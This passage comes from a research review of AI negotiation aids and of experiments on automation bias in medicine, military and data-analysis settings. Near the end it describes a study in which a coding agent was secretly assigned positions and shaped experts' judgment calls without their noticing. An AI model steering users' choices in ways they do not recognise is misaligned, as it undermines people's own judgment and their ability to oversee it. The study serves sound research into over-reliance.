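It isn't clear who the counterparts were, so the 48.2% figure could describe a moderate advantage or a very large one. Suppose two unaided people would split the $1,000 between the limits in the Honda case evenly, taking $500 each. If the counterpart is the seller across the table, a buyer who gets 48.2% more than he does takes $597 and leaves him $403. Her share is only 19% more than she would have had without the model. If the counterparts are unaided buyers in other negotiations, she takes $741.

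The 84.4% increase in joint gains also needs explaining. If the exercise had a fixed maximum, joint gains could rise that much only if unaided pairs had left at least 46% of it unclaimed. This is possible, since groups in the chip game left about the same share, but it would be a poor result for executives with long careers.

It is also unclear why the assisted pairs did better. Pairs in which both sides had a model shared 28.7% more information than unaided pairs, but within that group, pairs that shared more tended to have lower joint gains. If the unaided executives did not get the same training or time to prepare, that difference may explain part of the benefit.

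The study deserves little weight until readers can check its full methods. The available summaries give percentages without margins of error and do not explain how the researchers scored the deals. In AI meets Negotiation Expertise's *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, the presenter also says he has developed AI systems for sales and procurement teams, so he may benefit if people believe the results.

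The podcast calls the participants experienced negotiators, so even a sound version of the study would show only how AI affects experts. It also claims that good results require skill in both negotiation and using language models. If so, beginners might gain little from the tool while experts widened their lead. Testing the claim would require participants with only one of the two skills, and the summaries don't describe any.

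### Agents that follow written instructions

Users can also tell an AI agent how to bargain for them, so their skill can affect the result through their instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Each person wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Other participants negotiated over the same car themselves.

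The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the people who negotiated for themselves. According to slides by Imas and colleagues, people's personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, and the text of their instructions explained 63%. A better model made little difference.

The researchers define "machine fluency" as the ability to tell an agent effectively what one wants. Someone with little negotiating experience but much practice with AI may have more of it than a veteran negotiator who rarely uses a chatbot. In that case, an agent could reduce the advantage of negotiating experience but give people with AI experience a new advantage.

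However, a wide spread of results doesn't by itself show an experience gap. The paper highlights gender and personality, and results could vary widely with those even if experts and novices did equally well on average. Everyone also had the same goal, and the researchers gave them examples of good and bad instructions, while a novice working alone may have neither a set goal nor examples.

### A neutral model that improves a finished deal

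An AI can also serve both sides. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, paired 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web address by text chat. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the address by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In half of the experiment, the first agreement was final. In the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately after they had agreed, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted.

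The procedure relies on people being more open once they have settled the price. A buyer who needs the address for an urgent launch will hide her deadline while haggling, because the seller could use it to ask for more. Once she has a deal that he can't change without her consent, she can safely tell the model her deadline. If the seller also wants to finish quickly, the model can propose an early transfer.

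Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment that supports this idea. Suppliers who knew which location the buyer preferred recommended it 94% of the time after winning the contract, but only 42% of the time when asked before the auction.

Pairs adopted the model's proposal 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that people had hardly ever thought of themselves. People offered a revised deal rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Older software for the same purpose achieved much less. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That software used preferences people had stated before the talks, and pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves to get the better deal.

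This design can help beginners. Missing a possible trade is a common mistake, and a neutral model can find one without the novice having to spot it or match an expert's bargaining skill. If she doesn't like the new terms, she keeps the deal she had. But the model won't fix a bad price, because an opponent who benefits from that price has no reason to give it up.

The 87% also doesn't by itself show that the proposals were good. Yang and Nyarko infer from people's consent that the new deals left at least one side better off and neither worse off, but this follows only if people judged the terms correctly. Someone who accepts whatever a neutral AI recommends would also say yes, and might feel more satisfied afterwards. Repeating the experiment with some proposals that harmed one side in ways that weren't obvious would show whether people were judging the terms soundly or relying too much on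 the AI.

Participants also had written instructions about their role, which they could paste into the interview. A real seller has no such sheet, so she would have to know which facts about her situation mattered, and an experienced seller probably has a better idea of that. The model's questions can draw out some of these facts, but they can't cover a problem that neither the model nor the user has identified.

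People relied on the AI much more in the web-address sale than in the chip game. Players in the chip game had to hurry, and their suggestions came from an assistant that worked for one side and might lead an opponent to refuse. In the web-address sale, people already had a deal to fall back on, and the model drafted a better one. How much people rely on AI may depend on the situation at least as much as on who they are.

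### Suggestions during a live conversation

In the chip game, an offer is just a number of chips, but most negotiators also have to choose their words, and an assistant could suggest wording during the conversation. The Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit* describes a preregistered trial of such suggestions planned by Harang Ju of MIT. Ju randomly assigned pairs to negotiate by chat with no AI or with one of several kinds of suggested message. Some kinds were designed only to be fluent, while others were also designed to sound warm or dominant.

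The fluency condition separates help with expression from help with strategy. If fluent wording works as well as the other styles, a beginner may gain mainly by sounding more competent. Warm suggestions might help her reach a deal but leave her with less of its value, as happened with the agents in the MIT competition. The trial would also examine which people benefit most from each style, though its description mentions individual traits and receptivity but not experience.

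The summit page gives the trial's hypotheses but no results. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI meets negotiation* reports that Jared Curhan, who co-chaired a 2025 summit on the subject, concluded that real-time AI feedback can improve performance if people apply it thoughtfully. The article cites no experiment to support this, so it is best treated as expert opinion.

*AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, an entry in a register of social science experiments, describes plans for a larger trial in a real market. Buyers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, would contact sellers. The researchers would randomly assign 2,000 of these contacts to four conditions, then compare how often buyers got a deal and how far below the asking price it was. The entry listed the trial as ongoing, with an end date of 31 May 2026.

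Real sellers can refuse, stop replying or sell to someone else, so the trial could show whether an assistant wins bigger discounts but loses more deals, which a laboratory game might miss. To draw conclusions about novices, the researchers would also need to know how often each buyer had haggled before. The trial would not test over-reliance if the assistant always gave its best advice.

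## Trials of coaches, handbooks and visual aids for negotiators

A tool can improve a negotiator's results while she is using it, or it can teach her something she can use later without it, and a trial that measures one of these effects doesn't measure the other. For example, an aid worker who follows a checklist on her phone may get her truck through one checkpoint, but if the phone has no signal at the next, she can use only what she has learned from the checklist.

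In Yang and Nyarko's trial, the AI helped people only while they were negotiating the sale of a web address. Most of its proposals added terms about payment or the closing date. The trial ended with the sale, so it didn't test whether people would remember to settle these points in their next one.

To measure learning, researchers have to take the tool away and give people a new negotiation. Shea and colleagues did this with ACE, their coach for buyers.

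### How ACE checks a plan and an offer

An ACE user reads a scenario and writes down a walk-away price, a target and a planned opening offer. She then bargains by text with GPT-4, which plays the seller. ACE gives her feedback only after they have made a deal, using eight rules that the team drew up with negotiation teachers. Two rules cover the walk-away price and the target, and the other six cover the conversation.

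Suppose similar cars sell for at least $11,500 and the buyer can pay at most $13,000. Her target, in the lowest third of that range, can be as high as $12,000, and if she names a price first she should open at no more than $10,800. If the seller has already asked for $14,000, keeping the midpoint at or below her target lowers the limit:

(14,000 + first offer) / 2 ≤ 12,000

first offer ≤ 10,000

The reasoning is that the two sides often end up near the middle, so she should put the middle where she wants to finish.

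Each of her next three offers should stay below the midpoint between her own last offer and the seller's current price. If the seller's price is above her walk-away point, the rule uses the walk-away point instead. Suppose she opens at $10,000 and the seller drops to $13,500. Her limit is $13,000, so:

next offer < (10,000 + 13,000) / 2 = 11,500

If she offers $11,400 and the seller comes down to $12,900, her next offer should be below $12,150. She can raise her offer by up to $1,500 the first time but by less than $750 the second time, so the seller sees her concessions shrink.

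The remaining rules concern timing and wording. The buyer should start with small talk, be the first to name a price and give a reason with each of her first four offers. At the end she should compliment the seller's bargaining or mention how much she has conceded, without celebrating. ACE uses GPT-4 to find the prices in her messages and then applies the formulas. A newer model, GPT-4o, judges the wording. For each message with a mistake, the user gets an explanation and a corrected version.

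In one example in the paper, a user aims for $13,000 with a budget of $13,500, and the simulated seller asks for $16,000. The user offers $12,500, then $13,100, then $13,300, and finally pays the full $13,500. By the midpoint rule, the second offer should have been below $13,000.

The same example shows how the rules can go wrong. ACE's feedback gave $11,700 as the user's target. With an asking price of $16,000, the rules then call for a first offer of at most $7,400, although similar cars never sell for less than $11,000. An experienced buyer would probably point out that $16,000 is above the market range and refuse to bargain from it. A beginner who followed the formula might drive the seller away.

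The rules also depend on a sensible target. For a given asking price, each extra $100 in the target raises the highest permitted first offer by $200. If the buyer in the worked example had set her target at $12,500, the formula would have allowed a first offer as high as $11,000. ACE can correct a poor target because the scenario includes the market range and the budget, but a real buyer has to find that range herself.

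All the formulas are for haggling over a single price. They would not lead a job candidate to ask about the start date, and they do not cover red lines. Shea and colleagues also warn that they built the rules around an American style of negotiating.

### Buyers who used ACE did better in a new negotiation

The team recruited 374 participants online and randomly assigned them to three groups. Everyone first bargained for the Honda. One group then got ACE's feedback, another got suggestions from GPT-4 without ACE's rules, and the third got no feedback. All three groups answered reflection questions about the first round, then negotiated the rent for a summer apartment. Nobody received feedback on the apartment round.

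| | ACE feedback | General GPT-4 feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 119 | 129 | 126 |
| Average car price, before feedback | $12,891 | $12,889 | $12,948 |
| Average summer rent, after feedback | $7,528 | $7,751 | $7,827 |

The ACE group paid $299 less rent than the group without feedback, about half of the $600 between the owner's limit of $7,500 and the tenant's limit of $8,100. Shea and colleagues report that the ACE group improved by 0.38 standard deviations between the rounds, a small to medium effect, while the other two groups did not improve measurably. On rent alone, the ACE group did better than the group without feedback by about 0.54 standard deviations and better than the group with general feedback by about 0.40.

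The change of scenario makes this result more convincing. In an earlier pilot with 96 people, both rounds were about the Honda, so users might have memorised good prices for that car. In the main trial, users had to apply what they had learned to an apartment. They also bargained for longer, about 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 6.7 after general feedback and 6.0 after none.

In 100 simulated sales, a language model acting as the buyer paid an average of $12,788 after getting general feedback, compared with $12,984 without it. But people who got the same kind of feedback did no better than people who got none. A beginner who pastes a finished negotiation into a chatbot and asks for tips may therefore learn little, at least from a model like GPT-4. The trial can't show which part of ACE made the difference, because its users got the rules, the explanations and the rewritten messages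 together.

The simulated seller also gave in more easily than a person would. In the pilot, buyers who had used ACE paid an average of $12,485 in the second round, below the $12,500 minimum the seller was supposed to accept. In the main trial, rents varied too much to all fall within the two sides' limits of $7,500 and $8,100, so some deals must have broken one of them. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to be agreeable and don't bargain hard. Part of ACE's benefit may come from teaching people to keep pushing an opponent who eventually gives in, which would work less well on a landlord who can rent to someone else.

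Users were less sure that they had improved. They rated their improvement 4.34 out of 5 after ACE, 4.19 after general feedback and 4.17 after no feedback. Shea and colleagues call this difference significant, but the p-value was 0.08, so it could be due to chance.

The whole session took about 40 minutes, so the trial shows only that the gain lasted a few minutes after the tool was removed and the subject changed. Someone who uses ACE may have forgotten the midpoint rule when she looks for an apartment three months later.

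### Practice with a simulated opponent needs feedback

The group without feedback practised as much as the others but didn't improve. Trials of training for other difficult conversations had similar results. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counsellors practise with patients simulated by a language model. Those who also got AI feedback became better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said, while those who only practised did not improve at these skills and their empathy declined over time.

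*IMBUE* (2024) describes a similar trial with 86 people who rehearsed difficult conversations from their own lives. After one session, mastery of skills such as describing a situation and asserting a request had risen by 17.6% among people who got feedback during the simulation and by 0.1% among those who used the simulation alone.

A chatbot that plays a tough employer may therefore not teach a first-time applicant much unless she also gets feedback on her mistakes. These two trials measured how people communicated, not the deals they made, and the counsellors were learning to listen rather than to bargain. Still, the trials fit the older finding that negotiators learn from full feedback but not from results alone.

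Practice may help in a different way, by making people less afraid. An employee who knows what to ask for gains nothing if she is too nervous to ask.

### An AI coach against a handbook

*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents Trucey, an AI coach for people who want a raise, a promotion or time off. The user answers questions about her boss's personality and gets advice in small steps, based on a theory of negotiation. She then rehearses the conversation with the AI playing her boss. If she describes an anxious boss, for example, the simulated boss resists more.

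The team randomly assigned 134 people to Trucey, 66 to ChatGPT and 67 to a handbook. The handbook covered the same negotiation content as Trucey in plain text, with no AI. All participants prepared for an assigned scenario and answered the same questions before and after.

| Measure | Trucey | ChatGPT | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in fear of negotiating | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Change in willingness to start a negotiation | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
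| Change in sense of empowerment | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 80.5 |

Fear fell most with Trucey, but the evidence that it worked better than the alternatives is weak. The difference from ChatGPT was 0.27 standard deviations. Duddu and colleagues treat this as significant, but their test statistic of −1.8 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test. The difference from the handbook was only 0.08 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance, so reading about negotiation may reduce fear nearly as much as rehearsing it with an AI.

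The handbook's advantage over Trucey in empowerment is better supported, at 0.40 standard deviations with a p-value of about 0.01. Empowerment here means feeling that one's work has meaning and that one is competent and has choice and influence. The handbook's advantage in usability is less certain. The p-value is about 0.04 in the direct comparison with Trucey, but about 0.20 in a test across all three groups.

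Interviews with 15 other people suggest why the handbook did well. Several wanted to skim everything at once and return to the parts they needed. One compared the handbook to "having a printed map versus Google Maps". Another complained that an AI's first message already discussed what to do after the negotiation. ChatGPT's replies in the experiment averaged 363 words, and one interviewee said it was hard to get information out of such a wall of text. Trucey's replies averaged 136 words, but users couldn't see how much advice was still to come.

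Interviewees disagreed about rehearsal. Five accepted the idea but wanted a harsher simulated boss, because Trucey seemed too agreeable. Six rejected it, partly because a simulation can't reproduce the panic that might make someone freeze in the real meeting. Their views of the three tools may reflect the order they tried them in. The 11 who compared all three saw the handbook last, after 40 minutes with the two AIs, when the material was already familiar.

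In a later reflection, *AI-Mediated Negotiation*, Duddu, Parekh and colleagues (2026) recommend giving people an overview first, then a chat about the parts they choose, and a rehearsal last. They argue that people move back and forth between steps as they prepare. An employee who works out what she will do if her boss refuses may need to revise her opening request, and a chat that moves only forward makes this awkward. Chat suits rehearsal better because a real conversation also goes one turn at a time. The researchers haven't tested this order and did not measure mental effort directly. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of flipping through a text from the drawbacks of talking to an AI.

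Differences between the underlying models may also have affected the comparison. The 2025 paper lists GPT-4.1 for Trucey and GPT-4.5 for the ChatGPT condition, although it describes them as the same model. *Not My Truce* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o-mini for Trucey in the same experiment. If Trucey ran on a weaker model, the same coach with a better model might do better against both alternatives.

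None of the 267 participants negotiated afterwards, so the trial shows how people felt immediately after preparing, not whether they would get the raise. Less fear could help an employee who would otherwise never ask, but it could hurt one who goes into the meeting calm and badly prepared.

### A display for deals with many issues

Some tools stay on the screen during the negotiation and help the user keep track of it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, tested one in simulated talks about renting a home. Each of 32 participants played the tenant, and GPT-4 played the landlord. They negotiated over one, three, five or seven issues, such as rent, deposit, pets and utilities. Every issue had seven options, and each side could see only its own point values for them.

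Negotiating over several issues lets the two sides make trades that benefit both. If they settle on the middle options, a rent of $2,000 with all utilities except electricity included, the tenant gets 110 points and the landlord 120. If the tenant instead pays $2,200 and the landlord covers all utilities and cleaning, the tenant gets 120 points and the landlord 130. Neither side can tell from its own points alone that the second deal is better for both.

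There are 343 possible deals with three issues, 16,807 with five, and 823,543 with seven. Without the display, tenants' results held up through three issues, then fell by 1.12 standard deviations from three issues to five and by another 0.97 from five to seven. Because nobody negotiated over four issues, the decline could start at either four or five. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai cite a meta-analysis that found a similar limit of three issues in bargaining between people.

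The display consists of a grid and a bar. The grid has a row for each issue and a column for each option, with green shading on options that the landlord seems likely to accept and that are good enough for the tenant. The bar summarises all the issues. It narrows as the range of likely deals shrinks, and its position and colour show which side those deals favour.

To estimate what the landlord will accept, the software starts by treating all seven options as equally likely. After each of the landlord's proposals, it updates the estimate for every option:

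new probability ∝ previous probability × fit with the latest proposal

The symbol ∝ means the software then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the landlord has behaved consistently, the fit is 0.8 for the option he has just proposed, 0.4 for the options next to it and 0.1 for the rest. The full formula also marks down options outside the range of his past proposals.

If the landlord proposes option 5 on utilities, its probability rises from 14% to 40%, leaving aside the adjustment for past proposals. Options 4 and 6 get 20% each, and the other four get 5% each. If he proposes option 5 again, its probability rises to 64%, while its neighbours fall to 16% each and the others to 1% each. The tenant sees the green band narrow around option 5 and no longer has to remember every message.

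With the display, tenants' results no longer got measurably worse as the number of issues grew. The table shows how much closer their deals came to the efficient frontier, the set of deals in which neither side can gain unless the other loses.

| Issues | Points closer to the frontier with the display |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 8.94 |
| 7 | 12.4 |

Participants also reported less mental effort and more confidence with the display. Its effect on the length of talks is unclear, because the paper reports shorter talks in its results section but longer ones in its discussion.

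Practice may explain some of the improvement. Everyone completed four negotiations without the display before starting the four with it, so they already knew the landlord and the rental setting when they first used it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people can't forget what the display taught them. Results for a single issue hardly changed, which counts against a general effect of practice, though practice could matter more when there is more to keep track of. A further group that negotiated eight times without the display would have separated the effect of practice from that of the display.

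The fixed order also means that nobody negotiated without the display after using it. The researchers assume that it teaches people something they can't forget, and a final round without it could have shown how much, if anything, they retained. The trial therefore supports only the claim that the display helps people while they are using it.

### Whether the tools narrow the experience gap

None of these trials compared novices with experts, although the samples probably included both. Shea and colleagues did not divide their users by negotiating experience. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai report that their participants' experience ranged from minimal to extensive, but with 32 people they could have detected only a large difference between the least and most experienced.

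In the Trucey experiment, 195 of the 267 participants had worked for at least seven years and only four had worked for less than one. All of them had to have started a negotiation by text or email before. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people making their first request. In *Not My Truce*, Duddu and colleagues grouped the participants by personality rather than experience. Outgoing, organised and emotionally stable people gained most from the handbook. Reserved people who were less open to new things gained more confidence in their abilities from Trucey than from the general chatbot. Anxious, less agreeable people gained little from any of the tools. Reserved and outgoing beginners may therefore need different tools.

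In the original analysis, people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI did not predict any of the outcomes among the 200 who used Trucey or ChatGPT. This is slight evidence that AI experience matters little for this kind of preparation, but the statistical model had dozens of predictors for 200 people and could easily have missed an effect.

The recordings behind ACE suggest that people with some training still have much to learn. In 40 conversations between MBA students on a negotiation course, 15 buyers set a poor target and 18 made a weak opening offer. Only four closed the deal as the rules recommend. ACE will narrow the experience gap only if beginners make more of these mistakes than experienced negotiators do, or correct them faster.

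The Honda prices aren't enough to answer this question. The MBA students paid about the same on average as the online participants did in their first round, but the students bargained against other trained students, while the online participants bargained against a machine that was fairly easy to bargain with.

### Whether the tools help people catch bad advice

None of the trials included deliberately wrong advice to test whether users would notice it, so they provide no direct evidence about over-reliance. But the tools differ in what they give users to check advice against.

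Negotiators could use ACE's rules to spot some poor suggestions from chatbots. If a chatbot advises the buyer with a $12,000 target to answer an asking price of $14,000 with $12,500, she can work out that the midpoint is $13,250, above her target, and reject the advice. The check needs only arithmetic, so a beginner can do it as well as an expert, but it would not help the aid worker whose chatbot suggests handing over the patient list.

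ACE's feedback can also be incomplete. Shea and colleagues tested it on 26 conversations they had set aside. It labelled at least 90% of cases correctly for every rule, but it found only 63% of the relevant cases for giving reasons and 53% for closing the deal. A beginner who gets no comment on a message may assume it was fine.

A handbook may help most with omissions, because a reader with the full list of topics can see what a chatbot's reply has left out. Specialists can also check a handbook once for everyone, whereas each chatbot reply is new. But a handbook isn't tailored to the reader's situation, so she still has to work out which parts apply.

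The rental display could mislead people. It estimates what the landlord will accept from his proposals, but a landlord can ask for more than he needs. If he keeps proposing options that suit him, the estimated range moves towards them. The software also shades options more strongly when he has been consistent, so a steady bluff produces a brighter green band than an honest search for a deal. A beginner might take that band for the real zone of possible agreement, whereas an experienced tenant would suspect the bluff. The simulated landlord was instructed to maximise its own score, but the trial did not examine whether its tactics distorted the display.

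Asking people to decide before they see any advice might reduce over-reliance, because they can then compare the advice with their own plan. ACE has users write down their three prices before they bargain and gives feedback only afterwards. The coach in the chip game that Zhu and colleagues ran also had people decide first. Neither experiment tested giving the same advice first, so it is unclear how much deciding first contributed. Deciding first may also help beginners less than experts. A beginner who writes down a target of $13,000 can compare it with the chatbot's $12,500, but has no way to tell that both are too high.

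## Experiments in other fields on experience and AI advice

Researchers in medicine, security and finance have tested who follows bad advice, which the trials of negotiation tools didn't do. In a planted-error experiment, people work on a task with a known right answer while an AI suggests wrong answers in some cases, and the researchers count how often people accept them. Much of this research uses the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on a machine.

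### Radiologists at three levels of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

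| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the AI was right | Graded correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups were less than three percentage points apart when the AI was right and almost 26 points apart when it was wrong. The invented scores for a novice and an expert with the same AI tool followed this pattern too.

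Experience only partly protected these radiologists, since even the very experienced ones misgraded more than half of the images for which the AI suggested the wrong grade. The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Following the AI made sense given those beliefs, but 30% of its suggestions in the main set were wrong.

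Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well the three groups would have done alone or whether the AI narrowed the gap between them. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder to grade, the radiologists would have made some of these mistakes anyway. The system was a simulation, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the results concern advice that people believed came from an AI.

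In a later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

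This is good evidence that the AI's mistake caused the change, but each group read only 30 such scans, ten for each of three readers. One unusually careful veteran could have changed the result. The software in both experiments also only marked or graded images, whereas a language model's output includes arguments for its answers.

### Doctors who followed errors and doctors who ignored good answers

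Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

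The doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only three of the six cases had errors in the suggestions, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to look at the suggestions, and about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

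The trial didn't compare doctors by experience. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It shows that doctors with 20 hours of AI training can still follow mistakes in a model's advice. The researchers wrote these mistakes themselves, so the finding about how doctors respond to them is less likely to be out of date, even though GPT-4o is an old model and a current one would make fewer mistakes of its own.

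In an earlier trial, doctors made the opposite mistake and relied too little on a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to a model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants were 26 senior doctors and 24 trainees. Doctors with the model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Access to the model therefore improved doctors' scores by only about an eighth as much as using its own answers would have.

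The results may differ because of how the advice reached the doctors. Qazi and colleagues gave their doctors a finished diagnosis, while the doctors in the earlier trial had a model to consult and may have asked it narrower questions. An aid worker who asks a chatbot only to tidy up her plan gives it little chance to improve or ruin the plan. If she asks what to offer the commander, she gets a finished proposal, which she may accept as readily as Qazi and colleagues' doctors accepted a diagnosis.

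### AI knowledge and military training

Experience with AI may not steadily protect people from over-reliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

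Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, and combined these into an index from 0 to 1. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They attribute this to people with no background distrusting AI, people with a little thinking they understand it, and people with more knowing its limits.

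The count includes every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures reliance and not over-reliance. The fall at the top is also less certain than it looks. If b is a person's score on the index, the fitted equation is:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

By this equation, switching peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people more AI background went with slightly more reliance. The 16% figure is for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted averages peak at a lower score, near 0.2.

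Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

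Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The real difference may be larger, because the task has only two possible answers and wrong advice can mislead only someone who starts with the right one. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If they did about as well in the main rounds, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon roughly one in ten of their right answers and the public one in three.

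Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. This finding is doubtful because the analysis seems to count every easier round with AI advice, including those where the cadet kept a right answer that the AI agreed with, which isn't rejecting advice. The cadets saw AI advice in about 44% of their 1,180 easier rounds, or about 519 rounds, which is close to the paper's total of 516.

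Greater knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the cadets' advantage. They scored higher on the AI index than the public, but neither that score nor accuracy in practice predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were also more likely to be men, took the survey three years later and had military training. They were about 22 years old, so the comparison provides little evidence about long experience in the field.

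The cadets did pay more attention than the public to how reliable their adviser was said to be. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still undergoing testing. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Someone who asks a chatbot about a checkpoint gets no such label, so even a user who would consider reliability has little information for judging it.

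Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people follow more wrong advice when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice often make it wrong in a third or even half of cases, so they may understate how readily people would accept a rare mistake from a chatbot that has been right for months.

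### Experts who followed a coin flip

Most negotiating decisions have more than one defensible answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how an AI influences experts on such decisions. Their 50 participants practised causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Working with Anthropic's coding agent, they had to assess whether an advisory service had made the members of a fictional farming cooperative more productive, and then recommend expanding the service or ending it.

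The analysis involved four decisions, each with two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, a coin flip that the participants didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

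They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. That is what would happen if the agent settled 72% of the decisions outright and the experts settled the other 28% without regard to it, since they would agree with the agent in half of those:

0.72 + 0.28 / 2 = 0.86

Neither option was wrong, so this isn't over-reliance. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that such decisions depend on the experience and values of the person making them. An analyst who considers two measures about equally good loses nothing by taking the one the agent favors, but might have resisted a plainly wrong method. The 86% therefore can't be compared with the radiologists' error rates.

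Even so, the agent's leanings on the four decisions together were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations in an exploratory analysis, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent also argued for one of the two recommendations, again chosen by coin flip, but this moved people by only 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). The agent may have had more influence through the steps of the analysis than through open advocacy at the end. A chatbot that helps a negotiator decide which issue to raise first, what to disclose and when to name a price could similarly shape a deal without recommending one.

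When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A manager who asks a negotiator to explain her plan may therefore hear the chatbot's reasons without realising it.

Even participants who had already chosen a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The researchers suggest that agents ask for the user's position first or present the best arguments for both sides, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But the switching suggests that asking first may not be enough, which weakens the case for tools like ACE and the chip game's coach that have people decide before they see advice.

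The same report says that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 participants, all experts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference and could not compare experts with novices. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started, as KIberblick notes.

The experts may still have been better off with the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An expert can therefore do much better on the parts of a task that have right answers, even while letting the agent make many of the judgment calls.

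Another experiment, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), did compare people by expertise. In it, 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science took the same hiring test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less but more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output.

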